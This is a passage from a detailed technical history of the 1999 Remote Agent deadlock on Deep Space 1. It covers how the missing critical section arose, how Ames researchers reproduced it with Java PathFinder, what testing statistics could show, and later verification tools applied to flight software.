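NASA's public statements were most open in the days around the flight and less so afterward. NASA's home page for the Remote Agent, which it updated after the software became a co-winner of the agency's Software of the Year award for 1999, mentions neither fault and describes the software as having run for two days. The main accounts compare as follows:

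| Account | The deadlock | The lost message | Objectives met |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPL status report, May 19, in SpaceDaily | A small bug in very complex software | Had not yet occurred | About 70% |
| Rayman, May 23 | A bug in the software | Reported, along with the missing thrust | 100% |
| JPL, June 7 | A timing error between two parts of the program | Not mentioned | 100% |
| Nayak and colleagues, 1999 | A missing critical section in the code that ran plans | Reported as under investigation | 100% |
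| Bernard and colleagues, 2000 | A missing critical section in the code that ran plans | Reported, with the cause undetermined | 100% |
| NASA home page | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | All |

The June release was accurate about the number of objectives, but anyone who read only that release would have thought a single, fully understood bug had interrupted an otherwise complete test. Rayman had reported the missing engine confirmation in his log two weeks earlier.

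## How did the deadlock arise, and how was it reproduced?

The flight team traced the deadlock to a missing critical section in the code that ran plans. Over the following weekend, the Ames group that had checked the executive in 1997 found the same error without knowing beforehand where it was. Havelund and colleagues describe that search and print the faulty lines, with names changed for confidentiality.

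### Two threads that take turns

The printed lines are a short Lisp loop that forms the body of one thread. The thread waits for one event and then signals another. Like the 1997 daemon, it compares an event counter with the value it last noted before it goes to sleep. In outline, with A as the thread's name:

```
thread A, repeat forever:
    if the count of event 1 still equals A's note:
        wait for event 1
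    note the count of event 1
    signal event 2
```

In the Lisp version, a single "or" joins the test and the wait, so Lisp runs the wait only if the test is false. Another thread can run between the test and the wait, even though the expression looks like one step.

The printed Lisp does not include the other thread. Visser, Park and Penix, in *Using Predicate Abstraction to Reduce Object-Oriented Programs for Model Checking*, supply one in a Java version of the program, where it nearly mirrors A:

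```
thread B, repeat forever:
    signal event 1
    if the count of event 2 still equals B's note:
        wait for event 2
    note the count of event 2
```

B signals event 1 and waits for an answer. A wakes, answers with event 2, and waits for B's next signal.

In another Java version, from the paper by Visser and colleagues, thread A is called "Planner" and misses a signal from the executive. This name may have helped spread the mistaken belief that the planner failed. The flight team identified both threads as part of the executive, and the printed Lisp code reads its counters through ESL, the executive's language.

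### How one lost signal stopped both threads

Suppose that both counters and both notes start at 0. Two possible orders of steps are:

| Step | Safe order | Fatal order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A finds no new event 1 and decides to wait | A finds no new event 1 and decides to wait |
| 2 | A goes to sleep | B signals event 1, and its count rises to 1 |
| 3 | B signals event 1, its count rises to 1, and A wakes | A goes to sleep |
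| 4 | B finds no new event 2 and goes to sleep | B finds no new event 2 and goes to sleep |
| 5 | A notes the count of 1 and signals event 2, and B wakes | Both threads stay asleep |

The only difference is whether A starts waiting before or after B's signal. A signal before A's test is also harmless, because A then reads a count of 1 instead of 0 and skips the wait. The signal is lost only if it comes between the test and the wait.

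In the order that causes the deadlock, the counter still shows that A has missed an event, but A reads the counter only when it is awake. The next event would have woken the 1997 daemon, but only event 1 can wake thread A, and only B signals event 1. B will not signal event 1 again until it receives event 2, which A sends only after waking up.

### Closing the gap

The fix is to put the test and the wait in a critical section, as the group had suggested for the daemon, so that B's signal can't arrive between them.

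The Java version protects the operations for signaling an event and waiting for it, but not the test that comes before the wait. Both operations are "synchronized", which means that only one thread at a time can carry them out on a given event. In the test, however, A reads the event's counter directly and compares it with a private copy. In comments on the program, which NASA later included among its examples for Java PathFinder, Visser (2006) calls the private copy a bad optimization, typical of code that tries to avoid a slow waiting operation. Moving the test into the synchronized waiting operation would close the gap, because Java lifts the protection only at the moment the thread falls asleep.

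Both threads in the Java version need this change, because B has the same gap between its own test and wait. If A's answer arrives during that gap, both threads again end up asleep. Visser and colleagues report that the same pattern occurred in several places in the executive, and that all the others had a critical section. They describe the missing one as simply an omission.

The complete Java program can also deadlock in a way that these critical sections would not prevent. A starts by recording the current count of event 1. If B has already sent its first signal, A records a count of 1, finds the count unchanged when it checks, and goes to sleep, while B waits for A to signal back. The printed Lisp code starts at the loop, so it does not show whether the executive had the same weakness.

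### The weekend experiment

The Ames group heard on Tuesday, May 18, that something had broken down on the spacecraft, and offered to help. On Friday morning, the flight team gave the group the executive's source code and challenged it to see how long formal methods would take to find the error.

The group decided to run a "clean room" experiment, with no contact with the people who had debugged the executive. It set a deadline of Monday, when the flight team would return from mission control at JPL. The deadline reduced the risk of hints and imitated a real emergency in which a mission would need help within days.

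The group split into a front-end team and a back-end team. On Friday afternoon, the front-end team began reading the code, looking for the error or at least for suspicious passages. The subsystem was 10,000 lines of Lisp, according to Lowry's *Software Construction and Analysis Tools for Future Space Missions*. By Saturday afternoon, the front-end team had extracted about 700 lines but was not sure they included the error. It explained the structure of these lines to the back-end team but did not say which part it suspected.

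The back-end team spent most of its time working out what the code did. It then wrote a small Java model of the suspicious part, and on Sunday morning Java PathFinder found a deadlock in the model. This turned out to be the same deadlock that had stopped the executive five days earlier.

Reducing the code to a model took about two hours, compared with 12 person-weeks in 1997. Better tools account for only part of this difference. The new model also had to represent only two threads and the events they exchanged, rather than the main operations of a 3,000-line program, as in 1997.

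The group knew from the start that data from the spacecraft had been enough for the flight team to identify the error. It had also heard a rumor that the failure had something to do with "handshaking" between a planner process and an executive process. In a handshake, each side waits for a signal from the other, so the group looked at the code for events and waiting.

It helped even more that members of both teams remembered the daemon from 1997 and noticed that the loop resembled it. Havelund and colleagues write that this contributed greatly to narrowing down the search. The front-end team's silence about its suspicion made little difference, because people on the back-end team could recognize the pattern themselves.

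Inspection revealed a suspected flaw, a gap between a test and a wait, and model checking confirmed that it could cause a deadlock. This confirmation was useful because such a gap does not always cause one. Another thread might always send a further signal, or the program might never signal during the gap. SPIN's error trace showed an exact sequence of steps that left the model's threads permanently stopped.

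### Java PathFinder in 1999

At the time, Java PathFinder translated a Java program into PROMELA, and SPIN then searched the result. The translator was 6,000 lines of Lisp and had taken eight months to develop. The group had already tried it on several programs, including a 1,500-line game server and a NASA protocol for transferring files to and from satellites.

The first version of Java PathFinder could handle a large part of Java, including threads, exceptions and objects created at runtime. But it could only translate features that had a counterpart in PROMELA, which has no floating-point numbers, for example.

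The executive was written in Lisp, so the back-end team had to rewrite the relevant part in Java by hand. Havelund and colleagues acknowledge that this went against the tool's purpose. They had chosen to support Java because Lisp's future at NASA was questionable. The experiment showed that Java was convenient for writing models, but it did not test automatic translation of flight code.

Extracting the two threads also made the deadlock easier to detect. Havelund, in *Using Runtime Analysis to Guide Model Checking of Java Programs*, notes that even the next version of Java PathFinder looked only for global deadlocks, in which no thread in the program can continue. In the model, A and B were the only threads, so no thread could continue once both were asleep. On the spacecraft, the executive was still responding to low-level commands, so at least one other thread was running. A search of the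 whole executive for global deadlocks would have missed the error. To find it, the group would have had to add a specific requirement, such as that every signal from B eventually receives an answer.

### Counters that never repeat

Even the two-thread program has an unlimited number of states, because its counters rise with every signal. The threads can return to the same point in their loops, but never with the same counter values. Visser, Park and Penix report that the first and second versions of Java PathFinder both ran out of memory on this program without producing a result.

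For the weekend model, the group made the counters count modulo 3, going from 0 to 1 to 2 and back to 0. This left few enough states to search, but it also changed the program's behavior. If A has stored a count of 1 and three signals arrive before it checks again, the counter goes to 2, then 0, then 1, and A waits as if no signal had arrived. In the original program, the counter would be at 4 and A would continue without waiting.

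A model with this change could deadlock where the real program would not. It could also omit a real error that occurs only if A carries on. Havelund and colleagues call the abstraction informal because they had not proved that it preserved errors.

In this program, counting modulo 3 does no harm. After signaling event 1, B needs a new signal from A before it can signal again, and A always records the count before sending that signal. So the counter can never be more than one ahead of the count A last recorded. This argument would fail if a third thread could also signal event 1.

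The group ran into the same limitation in its work on DEOS, a Honeywell operating system for aircraft. DEOS numbered its scheduling periods, and each thread stored the number of the last period in which it had run. At first the group let the period number alternate between two values. Visser, Park and Penix explain that this was safe only because every thread in the part they were checking ran in every period. In the full system, a thread could wait longer, and after two periods the number would repeat, so the thread would seem to have run already.

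### Replacing numbers with facts

The group later applied a more reliable method, predicate abstraction, to both programs. The Remote Agent example uses its counters only to test whether two numbers are equal, so a single true-or-false fact, "A's note equals the count", can replace A's note and event 1's counter. A similar fact can replace B's numbers.

The user specifies which variables to remove and which facts to add. An abstraction tool then replaces every statement that changes the removed variables with one that changes the added facts. It uses the Stanford Validity Checker, a program that decides whether logical formulas are always true, to work out the correct change.

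Increasing the counter is the difficult case. If A's note equals the count and the count rises by 1, they are no longer equal. But if they already differ, the result depends on the numbers. When the count rises from 6 to 7, a note of 5 still differs from it, but a note of 7 now equals it. The tool has discarded the numbers, so it lets the model checker try both possibilities.

A note of 7 with a count of 6 can never occur in the real program, because A only ever copies the counter and the counter only goes up. Visser, Park and Penix warn that the extra possibility can lead to a false deadlock, with both threads waiting when they should not. Their solution is to track a second fact, "A's note is at most the count":

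| Step in the program | "Note equals count" tracked alone | With "note is at most the count" also true |
|---|---|---|
| A notes the count | Becomes true | Becomes true |
| B signals, and the count rises by 1 | Becomes false if it was true; otherwise may be true or false | Becomes false |
| A decides whether to wait | A waits if the fact is true | A waits if the fact is true |

The second fact removes the uncertainty about the increase. Given both facts, the second version of Java PathFinder found the deadlock 184 steps into the program.

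When predicate abstraction cannot determine the result of a step, it keeps every possibility, so the abstract program can do everything the original can do and perhaps more. If a complete search finds no deadlock in the abstract program, the original has none either. A deadlock found in the abstract program may not exist in the original, so someone has to check. The user also has to choose useful facts, which in this example meant noticing that a thread's note can never exceed the count.

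Visser notes that Java PathFinder could find the deadlock at a reasonable depth even without the abstraction, using unlimited counters, as long as it did not follow an endless path first. Trying the possible steps in random order is one way to avoid such a path. But a search can stop as soon as it finds an error, whereas showing that the repaired program has no deadlock requires searching every state, which an abstraction makes possible.

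### Could the group have found the error before the flight?

Havelund and colleagues ran the experiment to see whether their technology could have found the bug before the flight. Their success is good evidence that the model checker could detect the deadlock once the relevant code had been picked out. If the group had been given these two threads before the flight, it could probably have determined within a day or two whether they could deadlock. But to find the threads among 10,000 lines of code, the group relied on reading the code, the rumor about a handshake, and its memory of the daemon.

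The group also knew that there was an error to find, which affects how long people keep looking. In its earlier work on DEOS, for example, Honeywell had found a subtle scheduler error that testing had missed, and gave the group part of the code without explaining what was wrong. To save memory, the group disabled features such as creating and deleting threads at runtime. It found nothing, and often wondered whether Honeywell had accidentally removed the error.

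The error was still there, but it could occur only if a thread deleted itself after using much of its allotted time. The group then restored all the features and limited the depth of the search instead. According to Visser, Park and Penix, the first run with four threads found the error, which was at least 2,556 steps from the start. If the group had not known about the error, it might have taken the earlier searches as a sign that the scheduler was correct.

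The 1997 study is stronger evidence that model checking can find such errors in advance, because the researchers did not know whether the executive contained any concurrency errors and had no earlier example to work from. But it took much more effort, and the two hours of modeling in 1999 are not a fair estimate of how long a similar search of the rest of the executive would have taken.

Unlike the other hints, the group's knowledge of the daemon dated from two years before the flight. A reviewer could have searched the executive for similar loops and checked each for a critical section, but that search would not have helped find an unfamiliar kind of error.

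Havelund later showed that software could also have raised the suspicion. A race detector observes a single run of a program and reports variables that several threads use without a common lock. In the Java model, it immediately reported that the event counter was read without a lock. Havelund also added 40 unrelated threads with 10,000 states each, which gave the program more than 10<sup>160</sup> states. The race detector identified the two threads involved, and the model checker examined only those and found the deadlock, which took 25 seconds in total.

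This removes the need for someone to remember the daemon, but the test still began with a small Java model that people had written to reproduce a known error. Havelund acknowledges that the test did not apply the method automatically to a real, full-size program. To find the error this way before the flight, the group would have needed a race detector for the executive's Lisp code and someone to judge which of its warnings were serious.

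## Why was the error missed, and would more formal verification have caught it?

Two years of ground testing turned up hundreds of errors in the Remote Agent, but not the missing critical section. This was partly due to chance, since the faulty loop ran thousands of times before the flight without deadlocking, and partly due to the project's decisions about what to test and what to check again.

### What a clean test record can show

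The sources measure the ground testing in different units. Nayak and colleagues refer to thousands of earlier "races", occasions when the two threads could have deadlocked. In the June 1999 release from JPL, Muscettola counts about 3,000 runs of the program. Havelund and colleagues report more than 300 hours of system-level testing on JPL's flight system testbed.

The limit of one in a thousand for 3,000 runs is a case of a general rule. For *n* independent runs without a deadlock, the upper limit on the risk *p* per run, at 95% confidence, is the value that would make such a record a 1-in-20 event:

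(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

For 300 hours of testing, the same rule gives a limit of one deadlock per 100 hours. At that rate, the chance of at least one deadlock in the planned 48-hour flight would have been 1 − e<sup>−0.48</sup>, or 38%.

| Ground record without a deadlock | Upper limit on the risk at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| About 3,000 runs | 1 in 1,000 per run |
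| 300 hours on JPL's testbed | 1 per 100 hours, or 38% for a 48-hour flight |
| 32 formal tests on the three most realistic testbeds | 1 in 11 per test |

The last row adds up the tests that Bernard and colleagues list for the Papabed, the Hotbench and the Deep Space 1 Testbed. The rows differ so much because most of the 3,000 runs must have been on simpler machines. If all of them had fitted into 300 hours, they would have averaged only six minutes each. The formal tests on the Babybed alone came to more than 1,800 over six software releases, and its simulators skipped idle time.

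All these limits assume that the runs were independent and that conditions on the ground matched those in flight, and both assumptions are doubtful. Repeating a scenario on the same machine tends to repeat its timing too, so 3,000 similar runs provide less evidence than 3,000 independent ones.

Havelund and colleagues write that thread scheduling is "totally uncontrolled" during a test and depends heavily on the operating system and on whatever else is running. A tester can choose the goals, the initial state and the simulated faults, but not when the Lisp system interrupts one thread to run another.

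To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the gap between a thread's test and its wait lasts 10 microseconds, and the Lisp system switches threads 100 times a second, at moments unrelated to what the thread is doing. A switch will then fall in the gap about once in 1,000 passes through the loop. But if some regular activity on the spacecraft ties the switches to the thread's own steps, a switch could fall in the gap every time or never.

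Thread timing differed between platforms. Nayak and colleagues report that Lisp's thread scheduler originally relied on a very frequent external wake-up call. This went against the flight software's design principles, so the team changed the scheduler to use a less frequent call. The change shows that thread timing depended on the surrounding system, but it does not explain the deadlock, because less frequent switching would normally make an interruption in the gap rarer.

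The Remote Agent also reached the most realistic testbeds late. According to Bernard and colleagues, it was ready on the Papabed in November 1998, on the Hotbench in March 1999 and on the Deep Space 1 Testbed in April, a month before the flight. They do not attribute the timing of the deadlock to any particular difference between ground and flight.

More testing of the same kind would have helped little. If the true risk was 1 in 10,000 per run, 3,000 runs would have had a 74% chance of missing the deadlock. Those runs would have taken 23 years at the Hotbench's pace of ten in four weeks.

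Lowry describes another timing error that got through testing, on Mars Pathfinder in July 1997. A high-priority process that managed the data bus sometimes had to wait for a low-priority weather process to finish. If a communications process started running during the wait, it could delay the bus process so long that a watchdog timer restarted the computer. An engineer had left out a standard protection against this to save processing time. According to Lowry, the judgment afterward was that black-box testing, which looks only at a program's inputs and outputs, could not have detected the error.

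### An engine tested as a side effect

The Remote Agent team had limited resources and concentrated its formal testing on the domain models. Bernard and colleagues write that the team tested the engines and the interfaces between them "as a side effect". Every scenario that ran a plan also ran the executive's engine, but the testers chose scenarios to vary goals, devices and faults. They did not systematically vary the order in which two threads ran their steps.

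The problem reports gave little reason to worry about the engine. Of the 580 reports, 100 concerned the executive. Most of those were about its integration with the planner and Livingstone, and the next largest group was about its domain models. A negligible number concerned ESL, which was older than the experiment.

But a part of a program can have few reports because it has few errors, or because the tests cannot trigger the errors it has. The 1997 study suggests that the second explanation was at least partly true here, since the errors it found were in ESL's core services.

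Bernard and colleagues still defend the strategy as reasonable for old code, because an engine that has stayed the same for years and worked with many different models is likely to be robust. They concede that newer code lacks this record, and add that the deadlock shows how timing errors can stay hidden for years. The faulty loop was at most two years old, since its developers wrote it after the 1997 study. It had no long record of use, although thousands of runs had failed to expose the error.

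After the flight, the team concluded that testing models and engines together was not enough. For a concurrent system such as the executive, Bernard and colleagues recommend thorough formal validation of the engine's logic before anyone builds domain models on it.

Havelund and colleagues mention that the Remote Agent, as an experiment, did not have to meet the testing standards for flight software. Stricter standards might have exposed other problems, but they would have exposed this one only if they had required some analysis of how threads interleave. Additional ordinary tests would have had the same statistical limits.

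### Code written after the 1997 study

Model checking had worked well in 1997, but the group did not go on to check the rest of the executive. Havelund and colleagues give two reasons. The study was meant to evaluate the technique, and the group had neither the assignment nor the resources to validate the whole Remote Agent. The code that later deadlocked also had not been written yet.

Because of the second reason, no amount of additional checking in May 1997 could have found the error. The group would have had to come back later. Modeling 3,000 lines had taken 12 person-weeks, so at the same rate, the 10,000 lines that the group received after the flight would have taken about 40 person-weeks.

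Bernard and colleagues estimated that the whole formal testing program took four half-time engineers six months, or about 52 person-weeks. Modeling the code by hand would have taken almost as much work, but still less than one person-year in an experiment that cost $3 million. The modeling estimate is crude because the group would have been more experienced the second time, but a larger program also has more interactions to understand.

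Choosing when to repeat the study would also have been difficult. Errors are easier to fix when found early, but an early study does not cover code written afterward. A late study covers more of the final code, though programmers may still change it. Between January and April 1999, the change control board approved 48 of the 66 changes requested. An edit that removed a critical section after the last check could have reintroduced the same error.

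### A known pattern in new code

Checking newly written code for the kinds of errors found in 1997 would have been a much easier precaution. The necessary knowledge was available. Havelund and colleagues thank ESL's developer, Erann Gat, for responding to their error reports, and two of the executive's programmers for explaining the code and suggesting properties to check. The reports included the missed wake-up in the daemon and a suggestion to put its test and its wait in one critical section.

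The Ames verification group was well placed to look for the same error in new code, but it saw that code only after the failure. Some of its members then quickly recognized the pattern.

In *LISP in Space*, a CoRecursive podcast interview from years later, Gat, who changed his name to Ron Garret, recalls how the error got into the code. He says he designed the language to prevent race conditions and deadlocks, as long as programmers used only its own constructs. A programmer he supervised could not get the code to do what he needed that way, so he called a lower-level Lisp construct, which bypassed the protection. Garret blames himself because he handed over the work without making the rule clear.

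The faulty code printed by Havelund and colleagues fits this account fairly well. It reads the event counter under the name `esl::event-count`. In Lisp, a double colon gives access to names that a package (a separate collection of code) keeps internal. This suggests that the programmer bypassed the language by using ESL's internals directly, and so had to supply the protection himself. It doesn't prove this, because the notation also works for public names.

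Other details in the interview conflict with the published record. Garret recalls a formal proof that ESL kept its guarantees, but the 1997 group had searched a simplified model and found errors in ESL's core services. He also remembers the team freeing the blocked executive and letting it continue the scenario, but according to the 1999 reports, the team stopped the experiment and flew a different scenario three days later. His account of who wrote the code and why is more likely to be reliable because he supervised the work, but the interview does not include the programmer's side.

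If Garret is right, the project relied on a rule that nothing enforced, though enforcing it would have taken little work. A text search for `esl::` in code outside the language would have given someone a list of places to review, including the faulty loop.

### Would a model checker have found the deadlock?

There is good evidence that more formal verification would have caught the error if someone had applied it to the right code at the right time. SPIN found the missed wake-up in the daemon within seconds, although no one had suspected it, and Java PathFinder found the one in the loop. Both searches needed only small models.

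However, the result would have depended on how the modeler described the wait. The Lisp code tested for the event and then waited in a separate step, and only a model that also separated the two would contain the error. A design document might say only that a thread waits until an event has occurred. A model that treats this as a single step is correct, so a model checker would find no deadlock in it. A modeler could easily have combined the test and the wait without noticing, because PROMELA has statements that block until a condition becomes true.

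More formal verification of the executive's design would probably not have prevented the deadlock. Havelund and colleagues conclude from cases like this that source code is worth checking as well as the design. Checking a design may catch errors early, but code always contains more detail, and any added detail may be wrong.

Someone would also have had to choose which code to verify. The group had hints from the flight about where to look in 1999, but in 1998 every part of the executive would have been a candidate, along with the planner, Livingstone and the interfaces. The planner had more than twice as many problem reports as the executive, and its searches were still running out of time shortly before the flight. A manager with a few spare person-weeks could reasonably have spent them on the planner.

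Even a complete model of the executive would not have revealed the second fault in flight, the lost engine confirmation, because the message disappeared between the flight software and the RAX manager. If a model of that connection had allowed messages to be lost at any moment, it would have shown the Remote Agent's estimate of the engine's state diverging from the real one. But the team already knew about this weakness and had decided not to correct it for the experiment. Another demonstration might have changed that decision, though it would not have explained why a message could get lost.

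Repeating the 1997 model-checking study on the finished plan-running code would very probably have found the deadlock. Checking every wait in the executive for the error found in the daemon would probably have found it too, with much less work, but only because that kind of error was already known. Model checking could also have found unfamiliar errors, as it did in 1997.

### Do checked parts add up to a checked system?

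The team argues for formally validating the engines because many missions can share the work. If validating the executive took 40 person-weeks and five missions used it, that would be eight person-weeks per mission.

Lowry, who took part in both analyses of the executive, warns that software that works in one setting is not necessarily safe in another. His main example is the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket. Its guidance software included a component from Ariane 4 that converted a number related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer. Ariane 5's horizontal velocity was much higher, so the number no longer fitted, and the rocket destroyed itself soon afterwards, about 40 seconds into the launch sequence. Engineers can expect a mechanical part to keep working within a certain range of conditions, but Lowry considers it fundamentally mistaken to apply this idea to software.

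This objection is stronger against a record of successful tests than against an exhaustive search. Thousands of clean runs on one processor are weak evidence of how threads will be timed on another. If a model checker has covered every possible order of two threads' steps, and the model matches the code, the result holds on any processor. It can still stop holding if a new mission adds a third thread that signals the same event, or if a programmer bypasses the language's protections. Each mission would therefore have to check that the conditions behind the original result still held, which is less work than repeating the verification.

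The team also believed that confidence in the parts of a complex behavior could build confidence in the whole. Bernard and colleagues applied this argument to the planner's unfamiliar asteroid file. They also considered the domain models of the executive and Livingstone easy to test, because these models consisted of many parts that interacted loosely or not at all.

The deadlock shows that the principle does not hold in general. Each of the two threads worked by itself. Testers could have examined either one for months without finding the error if its simulated partner always replied at a safe moment. The error lay in the timing between the threads, so confidence in each one was no reason to trust the two together.

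Lowry offers a rough formula for how such interactions add up. If a program has *S* lines and each module has *M*, he assumes that the number of mission-critical errors is proportional to

(*S*/*M*)<sup>*N*</sup>

If modules did not affect one another, the exponent *N* would be 1, and a program twice as long would have twice as many errors. Lowry uses 1.2, which gives 2.3 times as many. For projects with very good development processes, he suggests 1.1, which gives 2.1 times as many. He extrapolated both values from cost and schedule data rather than error counts. Building up confidence in a system from its parts is safest where *N* is close to 1, as it may have been for the separate device models. The executive coordinated activities, so its threads were bound to interact.

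### Rival readings of the failure

Havelund and colleagues regard the episode as one of the more successful applications of formal methods up to that time. The missed wake-up found before the flight required an event to arrive within a tiny interval, so it could have seemed only a theoretical problem. In flight, the same kind of error stopped the spacecraft's control program within a day. Errors that model checkers report can therefore matter in practice, even when thousands of tests have not produced them. Nayak and colleagues, who had no stake in the 1997 study, also write that the deadlock is a strong reason for research on formal verification.

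The flight is weaker evidence that formal methods make a project safer, because this project had used them and its software still failed. Garret (2012), in *The Remote Agent Experiment*, the abstract of a talk at Google, lists the limitations of static code analysis, which examines a program without running it, among the lessons. In his account, the guarantees for ESL depended on an assumption about how people would use it, and the code broke that assumption. The study was limited by its small size, since the technique worked on the faulty code as soon as someone applied it there. But the method also requires people to choose which code to check and to model it, and in 1999 this took far longer than the search.

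The episode can also be understood as an ordinary failure of process. The project had a report of the error pattern, a known remedy and people who could recognize the pattern, but no step for applying this knowledge to the new code. This explanation accounts for more of the evidence than the others, and it agrees with Garret's criticism of his own supervision. The failure looks simpler in hindsight than it was. The 1997 reports described five errors in a program for which the team would file hundreds of reports, and the team had no way to know which error would recur.

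NASA presented the deadlock as a success for testing in flight. Muscettola called the bug an example of why the team tested the software in space instead of only on the ground, and JPL's *Autonomous Remote Agent* describes it as illustrating the value of a dedicated test mission. The claim is partly justified, because Deep Space 1 existed to take such risks, and the failure only took some time from an experiment, whereas a science mission could have lost data.

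A flight is a poor way to find rare timing errors, though. By the same calculation as for the ground tests, one successful flight would have ruled out only a risk of failure above 95%. If the threads had happened to run in a safe order that week, the Remote Agent would have completed its two-day scenario with the error still in place. Bernard and colleagues expected later missions to reuse the engines unchanged, so the next spacecraft could have received the same loop, with a successful flight as apparent evidence that it was reliable.

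## Can today's tools find such errors in real flight code?

In both of its studies of the executive, the Ames group spent far more time building models than searching them for errors. Over the next few years, the group built tools that needed less preparation and tested them on the Deep Space 1 deadlock.

### Running the program itself

*Model Checking Java Programs Using Java PathFinder* (Havelund and Pressburger, 1999) presented the first Java PathFinder, the translator to PROMELA, as part of an effort to bring formal methods into ordinary programming. But a translator needs a program's source code, and many Java libraries come only in compiled form. Visser and colleagues therefore built the second version around their own Java virtual machine, the program that runs compiled Java. An ordinary virtual machine runs the threads' steps in one order, but theirs can save the program's complete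 state, run a step of one thread, and later return to the saved state to run another thread first.

Saving complete states takes a lot of memory and time, because each one includes every object in memory and what each thread is doing. At first the tool filled 512 megabytes after about 50,000 states and examined only 20 states per second. Since a single step usually changes little of the state, the developers then stored each distinct part once, in a table, and recorded a state as a list of positions in the tables. Millions of states then fitted into the same memory, and the tool examined 500 to 1,500 per second, though SPIN was still at least ten times as fast.

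They tried the new version on the DEOS scheduler, which they had rewritten in Java. The program was 1,443 lines long, including the code that simulated its surroundings. The tool ran for hours without finding the known error. When they turned on partial-order reduction, which skips equivalent orders of steps, it found the error almost at once.

Visser and colleagues routinely analyzed programs of 1,000 to 5,000 lines, and thought it naive to expect model checking to handle 100,000 or more. The magazine Tech Briefs later described the tool as suited to programs under 10,000 lines, but said it had found errors in concurrent programs of up to 100,000. Both can be true because a search can find an error after covering a small part of a program's states, but must cover all of them to show that there are no errors.

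Analysis also took people less time. Lowry reports that one person could analyze 30 lines of code a day in 1997 and 1,000 a day in 2002. The 10,000 lines that the group received after the flight would have taken 333 working days at the first rate and ten at the second. This comparison makes the tools look somewhat better than they were. According to the slides *Practical Model Checking*, the early figures come from code that people rewrote by hand for SPIN, starting with the Remote Agent, while the later ones come from Java PathFinder's work on other programs, including DEOS after its translation into Java. The executive was written in Lisp, so someone would still have had to translate it.

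### Warnings from a single run

Runtime analysis is much cheaper than model checking because it examines only one run of a program. The race detector that Havelund applied to the deadlock uses an algorithm called Eraser, which keeps a set of candidate locks for each shared variable. Every time a thread uses the variable, the algorithm removes the locks that the thread does not hold at that moment:

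locks(*x*) := locks(*x*) ∩ locks held by the thread

If the set of locks held during every access to a variable becomes empty, no single lock protects that variable. In the Java version of the executive's two threads, thread B holds the event's lock when it increases the counter, but thread A reads the counter without any lock. The set soon becomes empty, and the detector gives a warning even if the run went well. To avoid false alarms, Eraser does not warn about missing locks while a thread is first setting up a variable, or afterward if the other threads only read it.

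Havelund added a second algorithm, GoodLock, to detect deadlocks over locks. Suppose one thread locks the camera and then the engine, while another locks the engine and then the camera. If each gets its first lock, both will wait forever for their second. GoodLock records the order in which each thread takes its locks and compares the records after the run. It gives no warning if both threads always take the same third lock first, because that lock prevents the deadlock.

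GoodLock would not have found the flight deadlock, because both threads were waiting for signals rather than locks. Eraser does find it, but only because the code happens to read the counter without locking it. If the code had locked the counter for the read and released the lock before the thread went to sleep, every use of the counter would have been protected. Eraser would then have given no warning, even though B's signal could still have arrived between the release and the sleep and been lost.

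Artho and colleagues studied errors that occur although a lock protects every single access. Their realistic example is one of the 1997 errors, the flag that a task set too late. The daemon read the locked condition and its flag together, while the task wrote them in two separate operations. Their algorithm records which variables a thread uses each time it holds a lock, and calls each such set a view. If one thread uses a group of variables together, another thread's views of that group must fit inside one another:

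| What the other thread uses under the lock | Result |
|---|---|
| The condition only | Consistent, since the thread may have no use for the flag |
| The condition, and later the condition and flag together | Consistent, since the second view contains the first |
| The condition, and later the flag only | Warning |

The task in the executive matches the last row, so a single run in which nothing goes wrong is enough to reveal the error that SPIN had found by searching.

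The method did less well at finding new errors. On four real programs it gave three warnings, none of which pointed to an error. The recording it requires also increased one program's running time from 0.8 seconds to almost six minutes. Artho and colleagues could not run the tool on the Remote Agent's Lisp code, so they used small test programs with the same flaw. They also acknowledge that the method cannot detect an interrupted operation on a single variable, so it would miss the flight deadlock too if the counter had been properly locked.

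The deadlock became a standard example for these tools, but the example is easier to check than the real executive. Visser and colleagues combined the race detector with a slicer, a program that removes all code irrelevant to a chosen variable, and Java PathFinder found the deadlock in the code that remained. The combined tool kept the threads named in a warning, the threads that had started them, and any threads that wrote data they read. It could safely ignore the 40 extra threads in the larger version of the example because they had nothing to do with the two that deadlocked. The real executive's threads shared a database and a lock table, so the same rule might have kept much of the program.

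### A contest on rover software

Brat, Giannakopoulou and colleagues describe a more demanding trial from the early 2000s in *Experimental Evaluation of Verification and Validation Tools on Martian Rover Software*. The trial used the executive of K9, an experimental rover at Ames. Like the Remote Agent's executive, it used several threads to carry out plans, and some of them watched a database of the vehicle's state. The organizers translated the core of the K9 executive by hand from C++ into about 7,300 lines of Java.

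They then put back errors that the developers had made and fixed. Ten were usable: four deadlocks, one data race and five errors in carrying out plans. Four two-person teams trained for three days, then had 16 hours for each of three versions of the program. One team used ordinary testing, one used runtime analysis, one used Java PathFinder, and one used PolySpace, a commercial static analyzer.

The organizers describe the results for several of the errors individually:

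| Error | Testing | Runtime analysis | Java PathFinder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple deadlock | Found | Found | Found |
| Subtler deadlock | Missed | Found | Found |
| Most complex deadlock | Missed | Missed | Found |
| Data race | Missed | Found in every version | Found only in the last version |
| Errors in carrying out plans | Missed two caused by malformed plans | Found the most | Found few at first |

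In the most complex deadlock, as in the one on Deep Space 1, threads were waiting for signals rather than locks. The runtime tool could not detect deadlocks of this kind.

Testing did poorly, even though the errors came from the project's own records. Brat and colleagues point out that such errors are probably the easiest to find by traditional means, since the developers had already found them. But only two people used each method, which is a very small sample, and the organizers gave each method to the people who knew it best. Brat and colleagues do not claim that the results apply to other programs or teams.

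The teams also reported 18 previously unknown errors, including three deadlocks, although some may have been the same error in different forms. Java PathFinder found only two of the 18, and another team also found each of those. The testers found two of the new deadlocks by changing the threads' priorities and inserting pauses into the code. That technique might have worked on the Remote Agent. A pause between thread A's test and its wait would have given B's signal far more time to arrive between the two. A program could insert such pauses throughout the code, so no one would have needed to suspect a particular line.

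The model checking team had trouble with the program's clock. To limit the number of states, the organizers had supplied a version in which a clock reading could return any value. The checker soon reported an error, and the team spent hours establishing that the reported sequence of events could not happen with a real clock. The report was caused by a real error, but the team could not see that from the impossible sequence. They then wrote a more realistic clock, which saved the team time but could have hidden some errors.

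The static analysis team worked on a separate C version with different errors, so its results cannot be compared with those of the other teams. Its tool, PolySpace, typically ran for eight hours and flagged so many possible errors that the team overlooked some obvious real ones. But while sorting through the warnings, the team read the code closely enough to find four errors of a kind the tool could not detect.

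### Model checking at JPL

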